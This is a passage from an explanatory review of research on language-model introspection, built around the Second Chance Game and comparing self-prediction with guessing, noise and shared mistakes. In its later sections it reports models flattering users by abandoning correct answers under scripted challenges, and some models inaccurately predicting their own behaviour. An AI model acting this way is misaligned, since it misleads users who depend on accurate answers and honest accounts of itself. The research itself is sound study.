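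Comşa and Shanahan's own example concerned a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with four models from OpenAI and Google, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence. The sentence could be about elephants, unicorns or murlocs, creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

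In a follow-up experiment, the models judged the temperature used to generate their own sentences and those of other models. They were no better at judging their own, and they did no better than guessing on either. Temperature is perhaps an unfair test, because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores, so the model may have no internal trace of it to detect. An inclination towards C, by contrast, arises inside the model.

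Earlier work by some of the same researchers tested models on something they do compute, the probability of a sentence. A model that has learned a language well should usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next. They then checked whether each model's replies matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The replies did not, which suggests that the models were not using their own probabilities in any special way.

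Results from other settings conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. Each model's behaviour was predicted just as well by the other model as by itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict what it would do, and helped more than explanations written by a different model, even a stronger one. Some of the models explaining themselves could draw on their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not produce any.

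The result also depends on which outside predictor a model is compared with. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with predictions based on how other models behave. It describes this as a stricter control than an imitator trained on a limited set of examples. It calls the self-descriptions generic, and found no sign that more capable models describe their behaviour across situations any better.

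Most of the negative results concern general tendencies, judgements about language or reactions to edits. The clearest positive result, Binder's, concerns a short answer to a single prompt, which a model could plausibly predict by silently simulating its response. The second-chance task is more like Binder's, since the model only has to recover one letter.

Even so, a model could predict its own answers perfectly and still fail Song and Lederman's definition. A third party who can run the model can learn that it answers C by asking it the river question once, which takes about as much computation as a silent simulation and is at least as reliable. The outsider in Binder's experiment had only a record of Llama's past behaviour and could not ask it the new question. Predicting one's own answer might therefore give privileged access, but only if the outsider is limited to studying past answers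 and may not query the model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model which simulates its own answer has privileged access, but they do not think this is enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model also uses those states to judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. For introspection in their strong sense, the model must represent something about its states, as a computer program does when it obtains a description of the values in its memory and acts on that description instead of merely using the values. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, similarly argues that models predict themselves better than other models can because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this does not show that they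 are aware of how they process anything.

In the river example, a model that computes "Don" and uses it to find the letter "n" would meet only the weaker standard. It would come closer to the stronger standard if it represented "Don" as "what I said last time". Researchers may not be able to distinguish these cases from behaviour alone, since both can lead to the same choice.

### What written reasoning changes

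All this concerns predictions that a model makes without writing anything first. If the model can write "This looks like the Don, so I probably said C" before answering a second time, the hidden answer becomes visible, much as if the experimenter had left it in.

A model that drafts an answer still has to recognize that the draft is useful and that its present inclination is an imperfect guide to its past answer. But it no longer has to hold an answer in mind without giving it, which is why Binder's and Naphade's groups both did not allow written reasoning. Drafting may also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed a lift on SimpleMC only in its thinking mode.

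In Ackerman's 2026 container game, models could also judge their own character's knowledge only when they reasoned in writing. Two control experiments without written reasoning help locate the problem. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each character knew. In the other, the models still read the story, but instead of choosing an action, they answered a question about a character's knowledge in one word.

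| Whose knowledge matters | Original game | Knowledge listed | One-word question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own character | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| A teammate | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |

When given the list, the models usually acted correctly, so they understood the rules and could act on what they knew. Without it, they lacked the information they needed and could not reliably report it even when asked directly. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the failure was in monitoring rather than control. The same models tracked a teammate's knowledge well from the same kind of story, so the weakness was specific to the model's own character.

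Reasoning models often make up for this by copying out parts of the rules and the story, which gives them something like the missing list. Across all the tasks, reasoning helped most with preventing unnecessary actions. Without it, models tended to tell another character what was in the container even if that character already knew or was an opponent. A second-chance task also requires a model to withhold its most readily available response, so reasoning could raise scores there by helping the model do this as well as by revealing the earlier answer.

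Models judged their own character's knowledge better when they referred to the character as "I" in their reasoning than when they kept the story's "you". Very frequent use of "I", however, was associated with worse judgments, as it occurred in passages where a model kept insisting that it knew the answer.

Written reasoning does not always make self-prediction accurate. In Zeng, Assis and Wang's benchmark, turning on a model's thinking mode raised average skill in some model families and lowered it in others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both reason at length before they predicted that the note about Alex's weight would not change their answers. A draft helps only if it matches the answer the model would actually give, and these two models instead drafted the answer they were supposed to give.

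## Choosing a different answer: self-prediction against simpler strategies

A model might raise its change rate without predicting its earlier answer at all, for instance by guessing. Ackerman considers three simple strategies of this sort:

- choosing at random among the four options
- choosing an option that seems implausible, which will usually differ from the earlier answer
- adding noise, so that the choice becomes more erratic and sometimes lands on a different option.

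All three would raise the change rate, but they would affect other results differently. Ackerman looked for those differences on the two multiple-choice sets, in the twelve model versions whose lifts appear in the earlier table. Two of the three tests need token probabilities, so GPT-5 and every Claude model except Claude 3 Haiku are missing.

### What each strategy predicts

The accuracy test uses only the questions that a model missed in the baseline test. Suppose again that the model answered "the Don" when the right answer was the Volga. Its chance of answering correctly the second time depends on what it does with the old answer.

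| What the model does with a question it missed | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeats its old answer | 0 |
| Guesses among all four options | 1/4 |
| Guesses among the three options other than its old answer | 1/3 |

A model that guesses on some questions and repeats its answer on the rest scores between 0 and 1/4. If it guesses half the time, for instance, it scores 1/8. Guessing therefore cannot explain accuracy well above 1/4. It is quite hard to exceed 1/4, because every repeated answer scores zero. A model that changes half of its wrong answers has to be right on more than half of those changes to do so.

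A model can beat 1/4 without predicting its earlier answer, though. If it reconsiders the question and works out that the answer is the Volga, it avoids the Don whether or not it knew it had said the Don.

The second-choice test covers only questions on which the model changed its answer. Three options remain without the old answer, so a random guesser picks the second choice a third of the time. A model that looks for implausible options picks it less often. In the river example, such a model would choose the Danube or the Dnieper, which have a probability of 0.125 each, over the Volga, which has 0.25. A model that has ruled out the Don because that was its earlier answer should favour the Volga.

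The last test compares entropy in the game with entropy in the baseline test. Ackerman expects noise to spread the probabilities more evenly, which would raise entropy. The full set of predictions has many gaps.

| Strategy | Beats chance on missed questions | Favours the second choice | Entropy rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | No | No | Unclear |
| Choosing an implausible option | Unclear | No | Unclear |
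| Adding noise | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Self-prediction | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |

Noise would probably favour the second choice too, because the Volga needs a smaller change to overtake the Don than the Danube or the Dnieper does. Frequent second choices are therefore evidence against choosing at random or choosing an implausible answer, but not against noise. Only the entropy test can distinguish noise from self-prediction.

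### Accuracy and second choices

Every model with a significant lift also beat chance on the questions it had missed, so random guessing does not explain the lift. Models may not even be able to guess at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to give answers in stated proportions, such as 30% of one option and 70% of the other. Across 200 calls for each set of proportions, at temperature 1, it gave its most common answer 98.7% of the time on average. When the researchers swapped the two options, the model switched to the other letter but still did not mix them. But these were repeated runs of the same question, and a model that always picks the same arbitrary letter for a given question could still look random across hundreds of questions.

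Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives exact figures for four models on the second-choice and entropy tests. The bracketed ranges show statistical uncertainty.

| Model | Question set | Second choice, as a share of changed answers | Game entropy minus baseline entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 56.7% (44.1 to 69.2) | −0.39 (−0.51 to −0.27) |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleMC | 70.8% (62.9 to 78.6) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.13) |
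| GPT-4o | GPQA | 43.5% (35.2 to 51.7) | −0.16 (−0.20 to −0.11) |
| GPT-4o | SimpleMC | 73.1% (65.1 to 81.1) | −0.07 (−0.11 to −0.04) |
| Grok 3 | GPQA | 71.1% (62.7 to 79.4) | +0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) |
| Grok 3 | SimpleMC | 60.5% (53.1 to 67.9) | +0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPQA | 60.9% (50.7 to 71.2) | +0.19 (0.12 to 0.26) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SimpleMC | 60.6% (53.1 to 68.1) | +0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) |

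All eight second-choice shares are above a third, though GPT-4o's share on GPQA is only just above it, so none of the four models favored implausible options. The shares are also well below the roughly 100% expected from a model that always ruled out its old answer and chose the best remaining option. Drift in the models' preferences could explain some of the gap.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had lower entropy in the game than in the baseline test, meaning they were more decided, while xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had higher entropy. In the interim report, Ackerman considered GPT-4.1 the strongest case for self-prediction and suspected that most of the other models lacked it and used some other strategy instead.

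The published paper extends the tests to all twelve versions. The table gives the first test that each one failed.

| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Passed all | Passed all |
| GPT-4o | Passed all | Passed all |
| GPT-4o Mini | Passed all | Passed all |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, non-thinking | Passed all | No lift |
| Grok 3 | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Qwen 3 | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
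| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No lift | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Second choice not favoured | Second choice not favoured |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, thinking | Second choice not favoured | Second choice not favoured |
| DeepSeek Chat (V3) | No lift | Second choice not favoured |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No lift | No lift |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both sets. But some of the failures are weak evidence about self-prediction. Four of the five second-choice failures came from models in thinking mode. Ackerman notes elsewhere in the paper that such models return probabilities with very low entropy, because they have settled on an answer by the time they produce the letter. If the chosen letter has nearly all the probability, the ranking of the other three may be close to arbitrary, and the "second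 choice" may not be an answer the model seriously considered.

### Why raised entropy is hard to read

Seven of the nineteen significant lifts failed only the entropy test, but a model that avoids its old answer can also end up with higher entropy, as the river example shows.

| State of the model | A: Danube | B: Volga | C: Don | D: Dnieper | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards C at baseline | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
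| Same model, with the weight of C halved | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.92 |
| Same model, with C ruled out | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Nearly certain of C at baseline | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Same model, with C ruled out | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 1.58 |

Perfect self-prediction raises entropy more than sixfold for the model that was nearly certain of the Don, because it has no clear second choice. For the model that was only leaning towards the Don, entropy falls if it rules the Don out completely and rises if it merely becomes less likely to say it. Partial avoidance seems quite likely, since even the best lifts are about half of the maximum. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 may therefore have been adding noise, or predicting their old answers and partially avoiding them.

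Ackerman also suggests that the game may confuse the models, since it presents them with an odd history in which their own answer is missing. The neutral control has the same gap, but entropy did not rise there in most of the models whose entropy rose in the game. In those models, the rise came from a few words about being wrong, which the control leaves out. Ackerman thinks these models may be adding variability strategically, to compensate for not being able to predict themselves, but doubts whether a model can do this on purpose.

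*Certain but not Probable?* (2025) compared prompts such as "Pick a book of the Bible" with versions that added a phrase like "uniformly at random", and found that the extra words generally raised GPT-4.1's entropy. GPT-4.1 can apparently spread its probability over more answers when prompted to, which makes it more interesting that its entropy fell in the Second Chance Game.

A fall in entropy is not conclusive either, because noise can also lower entropy. If a model has no preference among the four options, random shifts in its scores can only make the probabilities less equal. Some of the fall could also come from questions on which a model repeated its old answer more confidently. The entropy test is therefore the weakest of the three, although it is the only one that separates the three OpenAI models from Grok 3 and Qwen 3.

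Grok 3's results are another reason to be cautious about interpreting a failed test. In the Delegate Game, it sometimes passed a question to its teammate and volunteered the answer it would have given. On the short factual questions, these answers often matched its baseline answers, especially where the baseline probability had been high. Yet on the same question set in the Second Chance Game, Grok 3 did not raise its change rate at all. Ackerman infers that a model may be able to attend to its internal states without being able to use them strategically. A simpler explanation is that Grok 3 was just answering the question while delegating it, which is easier than holding an answer back.

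### What the OpenAI models have in common

The three models that passed everything were the three from OpenAI. If passing had nothing to do with the developer, the chance of this would be 1 in 220. That figure overstates the evidence, because nobody predicted the pattern in advance and models from one developer are not independent of each other. Also, the only Anthropic model tested was a small one from early 2024. Still, capability is a poor explanation for the pattern, since GPT-4o Mini passed and several stronger models did not. Ackerman takes the pattern as another sign that post-training plays a part.

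OpenAI's models may follow the instruction to choose a different answer more strictly. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes GPT-4.1 as trained to follow instructions more closely and more literally than its predecessors. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o is one of those predecessors and it also passed. Even a model that follows the instruction strictly still has to work out which answer it gave before, or find a substitute for that information.

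Research on a different ability shows that one stage of post-training can matter a great deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The paper tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. After pre-training, and after supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the model could not tell whether a concept had been injected. It could after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

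The researchers then trained the fine-tuned copy themselves. When they trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, its rate of correct detections exceeded its rate of false alarms by 14.4 percentage points. When they used only the preferred replies, the rate of false alarms was higher by 13.5 points. The ability seems to have come from the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, not from the preferred replies themselves. Detecting a planted concept differs greatly from avoiding an old answer, so this does not explain the OpenAI results. But running the Second Chance Game on the same series of copies would show whether the lift also appears at a particular stage.

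### The answer anyone would give

A fourth explanation could fit the results of all three tests. The model may avoid the answer that any similar respondent would give, without having any model of itself. The Don, for example, may be the usual mistake on the river question. A model that learns a wrong answer was given could avoid the Don for that reason, as an experienced teacher would, and choose the Volga as the best remaining answer. It would then beat chance on missed questions and favour its second choice, and its entropy need not rise.

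This strategy works only if models mostly make the same mistakes, and they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, but also between accurate models with nothing obvious in common. Agreement on a test of Colombian law was higher than in either collection, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026).

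By Kim and colleagues' first figure, a model that avoided the usual mistake on every such question would avoid its own mistake on at least 60% of them, which is about as well as the best models did in the Second Chance Game. The generic strategy could therefore produce lifts this small, provided that a model can identify the usual mistake. The strategy would also work better for newer and more accurate models, because their mistakes overlap more, and Ackerman found that these models do better at the game.

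Research on how models describe their general behaviour makes this explanation more plausible. *Strangers to Themselves* asked twelve model versions how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Even when the models could see the exact test items, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about AI agents in general. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models almost as well as the model itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* also acknowledges that a correct self-report may rest on general knowledge of how language models behave.

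*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a similar shortcut in an experiment that had seemed to show models reporting on their own internal activity. The models learned from examples to label sentences according to the internal state each sentence produced. Simple classifiers that received only the input, and none of the model's later processing, did as well as the models or better, so the task could be done without self-knowledge. When the researchers reassigned the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than they would have by always giving the most common label.

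Evidence from single answers is more favourable to self-prediction. Binder's fine-tuned Llama predicted its own replies better than GPT-4o predicted them, and Naphade and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction on tasks they had chosen because models' outputs varied. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests why. A model computes its answer to a prompt as it processes that prompt, so it can draw on that computation to predict the answer, but no single computation contains the rate at which it gives in to users. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that Song and colleagues found models generally predict similar models better, and being the same model adds nothing beyond that similarity. An advantage over a very different model might therefore show only that the two models would predict different typical answers.

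### A control with two models

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell a model that *another* model's answer was wrong, and look at questions on which the two models' baseline answers differ, such as one where model X says the Don and model Y says the Dnieper. Questions on which both say the Don would not help, because a model that avoids the Don could be avoiding its own answer, the other model's answer or the usual mistake.

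The ordinary game can help distinguish self-prediction from a shared idea of the usual mistake if both models play it. Models that share this idea should avoid the same river. If X avoids the Don and Y avoids the Dnieper, each more often than in its own neutral control, they are not relying on a shared idea. But X may still answer the question silently and assume that everybody would say the Don, in which case it is using its own answer without treating it as its own.

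Testing this requires changing the message. In one version, X reads "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." In the other, it reads "Another model's answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer from that model's." Neither version includes the earlier answer.

| What model X is doing | Told that its own answer was wrong | Told that Y's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding its own earlier answer | Avoids the Don | Is freer to say the Don |
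| Avoiding the answer anyone would give | Avoids the Don | Avoids the Don just as much |
| Predicting each model separately | Avoids the Don | Avoids the Dnieper |

Even a model with excellent self-knowledge might sometimes abandon the Don on learning that Y was wrong. Models share many mistakes, so the news about Y is some evidence against X's own answer. The useful measure is therefore the difference between the two change rates on the same questions:

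difference = change rate after "your answer" − change rate after "another model's answer"

The difference should be close to zero if X is avoiding the answer anyone would give, and clearly positive if X is avoiding its own answer.

A positive difference could also arise because a model reacts more strongly to criticism of itself than to criticism of someone else. The experimenter could measure this by repeating both messages with the criticised answer visible. If "your answer" produces the same extra changes when X can read the letter, the wording explains the difference. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* provides a workable template for the prompts. It replaced either the model's own answer or another model's answer with "xx", and the other model could be fictional.

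Models also tend to be unsure about the questions on which they disagree, so their answers will change more than usual. The neutral control therefore has to use the same questions. Ideally, the test would include only questions that both models missed, so that both messages are true.

These restrictions exclude many questions. Suppose two models both missed the same 40% of Ackerman's 947 multiple-choice questions, or about 379. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60% of those, about 152 questions would remain, and if they did so for 87%, only about 49 would. With so few questions, the experiment could not detect differences of a few percentage points, so it would need either a much larger set of questions or two models with unusually different mistakes.

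## Whether the model believes it was wrong: honest and false feedback

In the Second Chance Game, the message that the earlier answer was incorrect is honest on questions the model missed and false on questions it got right. The models Ackerman tested got 48% of the multiple-choice questions right on average, so nearly half the feedback was false for a typical model. They averaged 22.8% on the short-answer questions, so less than a quarter of the feedback was false there.

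False feedback also tends to be given on the answers a model is most confident in, because models usually assign higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones. The tendency is moderate. Ackerman paired right answers with wrong ones and found that the right answer had the higher token probability in 50% to 75% of pairs, depending on the model, where 50% means no relationship. False feedback is therefore sometimes given on lucky guesses, and honest feedback on confident mistakes.

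### Disbelief and obedience

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the Volga, which is the right answer, and then reads that its answer was incorrect. It answers the Volga again, and the game counts this as a failure. But the model may have correctly worked out that it had said the Volga, and then given more weight to its knowledge of rivers than to the message. A repeated answer can therefore come from disbelief rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Disbelief here need only mean that the message hardly lowers the probability the model assigns to its old answer.

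A changed answer is ambiguous too. The prompt tells the model to choose a different answer, so a model might drop the Volga to follow instructions while still treating it as the most likely answer. The game still tests self-prediction in that case, but a high change rate is poor evidence that models accept correction.

Ackerman's milder prompt lowered the rate of changed answers by only a few points. But after being told they were wrong, most readers would take even "Choose again" as a request for a different answer, so the instruction to change may matter more than this comparison suggests.

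Ackerman's paper does not report change rates separately for honest and false feedback, so it doesn't show whether models changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones. The nearest result is accuracy on the questions a model had missed, where all the feedback was honest. A model that scored above the chance level of 25% on those questions must have changed more than a quarter of its wrong answers. The results give no similar minimum for right answers. Anyone who reruns the game with Ackerman's published source code could calculate the missing rates.

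### How much the message should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let p be the probability that the old answer was right, as judged before the feedback arrives. Let r be the reliability of the feedback, meaning the share of answers, right or wrong, on which its verdict is correct. The verdict "wrong" can arise in two ways. Either the answer was right and the verdict is mistaken, which has probability p(1 − r), or the answer was wrong and the verdict is correct, which has probability (1 − p)r. The chance that the answer was right after all is therefore

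p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

With feedback that is 90% reliable, a model that was 95% confident should still think it was probably right:

0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

For a model that was 50% confident, the same calculation gives 0.10. The same feedback should therefore leave the first model fairly confident in its old answer and this one nearly certain that its answer was wrong.

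To decide what to answer next, the model also has to compare its old answer with the alternatives. The feedback multiplies the old answer's probability relative to each alternative by (1 − r)/r, which is one ninth at 90% reliability. The model should therefore switch to the most probable alternative if that was originally more than a ninth as probable as the old answer. The table applies this rule to the two models that favoured the Don in the earlier river example.

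| State of the model | Don, before feedback | Don, after | Volga, after | Best answer now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the Don | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Volga |
| Nearly certain of the Don | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.07 | Don |

The model that was nearly certain should answer "the Don" again, even though that answer is wrong and the feedback is honest. For this model, the feedback would have to be about 99% reliable before another river became as probable as the Don.

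Every answer in the actual game receives the verdict "incorrect", so the verdict is as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one and is no evidence of which it was. This is equivalent to a reliability of 0.5, at which the formula returns p. If a model knew how Ackerman had built the game, the verdict would give it no reason to doubt its old answers, and only the instruction would give it a reason to change them. Ackerman's message doesn't mention reliability, so a model has to rely on what its training has taught it about people who tell it that it is wrong.

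### Why unsure answers change most

Every model whose token probabilities Ackerman could examine for the published paper changed its unsure answers most often, even though confident answers should be the easiest to identify and avoid. The Bayesian example may explain this, because a model that knew exactly what it had said and tried to be right would also drop its unsure answers and keep its confident ones.

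The same reasoning weakens Ackerman's argument that a model able to work out its old answers should change at least 75% of them. That argument assumes that the model accepts the feedback and tries to comply. Suppose instead that a model got 48 questions out of 100 right, remembers every answer perfectly, keeps all the right ones and drops all the wrong ones. It changes 52 answers. If its neutral change rate is 20%, its normalised lift is

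(0.52 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.40

which is not far below the best lifts that Ackerman found. No real model could sort its answers this well, given how loosely their probabilities track correctness. But the example shows that a model may fall well short of 75% and still have excellent self-knowledge.

There are two reasons not to attribute too much of the low scores to disbelief. A model that doubts the message can still obey it, so disbelief would lower scores only if the model also prioritized being right over following instructions. And if disbelief lowered scores a lot, scores should be higher on the short-answer questions, where far less of the feedback was false. Scores on the two formats were similar, although the lack of listed alternatives on short-answer questions could have cancelled the advantage.

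Ackerman's interpretation is that models simulate themselves differently from people, possibly because they lack anything like the hippocampus, a part of the mammalian brain used both for recalling facts and for simulating one's own behaviour. That might explain why the scores are low, but not why the answers that change are the ones the model is unsure of.

Drift explains this pattern more directly, because answers the model is unsure of would change more often even if the message had no effect. They should also change more often in the neutral control. Attributing the pattern to the feedback would require showing that the link between entropy and change is stronger in the game than in the control.

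Another possibility is that a model identifies its old answer but can only partly suppress it. Suppose it halves the weight of the Don relative to the other rivers. That would change its answer if it was only leaning towards the Don, but not if it was almost certain. Halving the weight is mathematically the same as the Bayesian calculation with feedback that is two-thirds reliable. A model that only somewhat believes the message and a model that only somewhat suppresses its old answer would therefore have the same token probabilities, so the experimenter has to vary how believable the feedback is to tell them apart.

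### An adviser that did not exist

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, does this with advice instead of a verdict. In the main experiments, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities and got about three-quarters of them right. It then saw each question again, with advice from another language model, and gave a final answer.

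Kumaran and colleagues varied the second prompt in three ways:

- The model's original answer was either visible or replaced with "xx".
- The adviser agreed with that answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer replaced with "xx".
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten points.

The researchers invented the adviser, along with its answers and accuracy, which let them ask the model every question in all 36 combinations.

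Gemma changed its answer far more often when it could not see it.

| Advice | Earlier answer hidden | Earlier answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Adviser disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Adviser agreed | Almost never | Never |
| Adviser's answer replaced with "xx" | About 12% (implied by the other figures) | Never |

The 12% in the last row is equivalent to Ackerman's neutral change rate. Even without advice, Gemma's change rate fell steadily as its initial confidence rose, as the drift explanation predicts.

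The 85% is weak evidence of self-prediction, although it looks much better than any score in the Second Chance Game. An adviser who disagrees on a two-option question names the other option, so Gemma could follow the advice without any idea what it had answered before. Ackerman's message doesn't name an option for the model to adopt.

The experiment is more useful as a measure of how strongly a model reacts to being contradicted. When Gemma's answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, the model nearly always changed its answer if its initial confidence was below a rough threshold, and the change rate dropped steeply above it. An ideal reasoner choosing between two options should switch if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's thresholds were much higher than that.

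| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner would switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, and Gemma was told this in the prompt. It still usually abandoned answers in which it had, for example, 70% confidence. Gemma gave more weight to advisers with higher stated accuracy, but it treated a 60% accurate adviser roughly as an ideal reasoner would treat a 92% accurate one.

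Kumaran and colleagues also compared the change in Gemma's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 73%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 61%. Supporting advice had a nearly ideal effect, moving Gemma's confidence 1.095 times as far as it should have. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, but simple deference would presumably have inflated the effect of agreement as well.

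These results make disbelief a less likely explanation for low scores in the Second Chance Game. If models generally overreact to contradiction, they should be too ready to believe the message "Your answer was incorrect." But the two kinds of contradiction may work differently, because some of the overreaction to advice probably comes from seeing a specific alternative in the text, and Ackerman's message doesn't include one.

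### Standing by one's own answer

When Gemma was shown its original answer and the adviser's answer was replaced with "xx", it never switched, and its confidence averaged about 0.21 above the ideal. The only new information it had was its own earlier choice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for favouring an option because one has already chosen it.

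The researchers checked whether Gemma was just repeating the visible letter. They used an easier task, in which Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even. It always got this right, but they sometimes replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. Gemma switched from the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and from its real answer only 8.8% of the time, so its answers evidently still depended on the question.

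The bias largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the original answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed hidden answers 31.3% of the time and visible ones 33.2%. The bias remained in a version with invented cities, whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. Gemma changed hidden answers 33.2% of the time and visible ones 17.2%, so the bias did not come from a general preference for what is written in the prompt over what the model has learned.

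The researchers also found a choice-supportive bias in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) later found a similar bias in six open-weight models, which assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. The journal version of the advice study, by Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and co-authors (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), describes two competing mechanisms: a pull towards consistency with the model's earlier answer and an oversensitivity to contradiction.

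A second-chance task with a hidden answer removes the first of these, at least on the surface, because the model doesn't see an answer attributed to it that it could defend. The tendency to defend an answer could conceivably return once a model has silently worked out what it said, in which case the models that best predict their own answers would also be the most likely to repeat them. This is speculative, and a model that merely computes "the Don" without treating it as its own earlier answer would have no such tendency.

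### Right answers that models give up

Other researchers have split their results by whether the first answer was right, but the models they tested could still see that answer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged each answer with a scripted objection. One was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the others, the user claimed to be an expert, was upset by the answer, or said that everyone else disagreed.

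| Outcome after a challenge | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer replaced with a wrong one | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Right answer withdrawn without a clear replacement | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Wrong answer corrected | 12.5% | 14.0% |

So asking these models to double-check does more harm than good if they are right to begin with. The figures don't show whether the models could tell true challenges from false ones, though, because a model that gives up a wrong answer often switches to another wrong answer, and the last row leaves those cases out. Qwen gave up right answers most often after the plain "Are you sure?" (49.7%), and Llama after the emotional appeal (52.4%). A second-chance task that uses a single wording may therefore make one model look more open to correction than another for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge.

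These are very small models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven much stronger ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and compared each reply to a challenge with a control that removed only the challenge. In one task, the model follows a small program that updates two counters, then says whether the result passes a threshold. Six of the models did this task, and two of them behaved in opposite ways.

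Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points, when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently. It did this by redoing the arithmetic. Its replies contained visible calculations 15% of the time in the control, compared with 70% to 91% under most of the politely worded challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up its right answers more often than its wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it showed no working, it switched 98% of the time.

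A single change rate would hide this difference, as it does in the Second Chance Game. Sonnet's changes depended on whether the feedback was true, because it checked, while Haiku mostly deferred. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes giving up a right answer when the user has offered no new information from correcting a wrong one after seeing relevant evidence. The bare message "Your answer was incorrect" fits neither case neatly, because it provides no evidence about rivers but gives a model good reason to reconsider if it comes from a reliable source.

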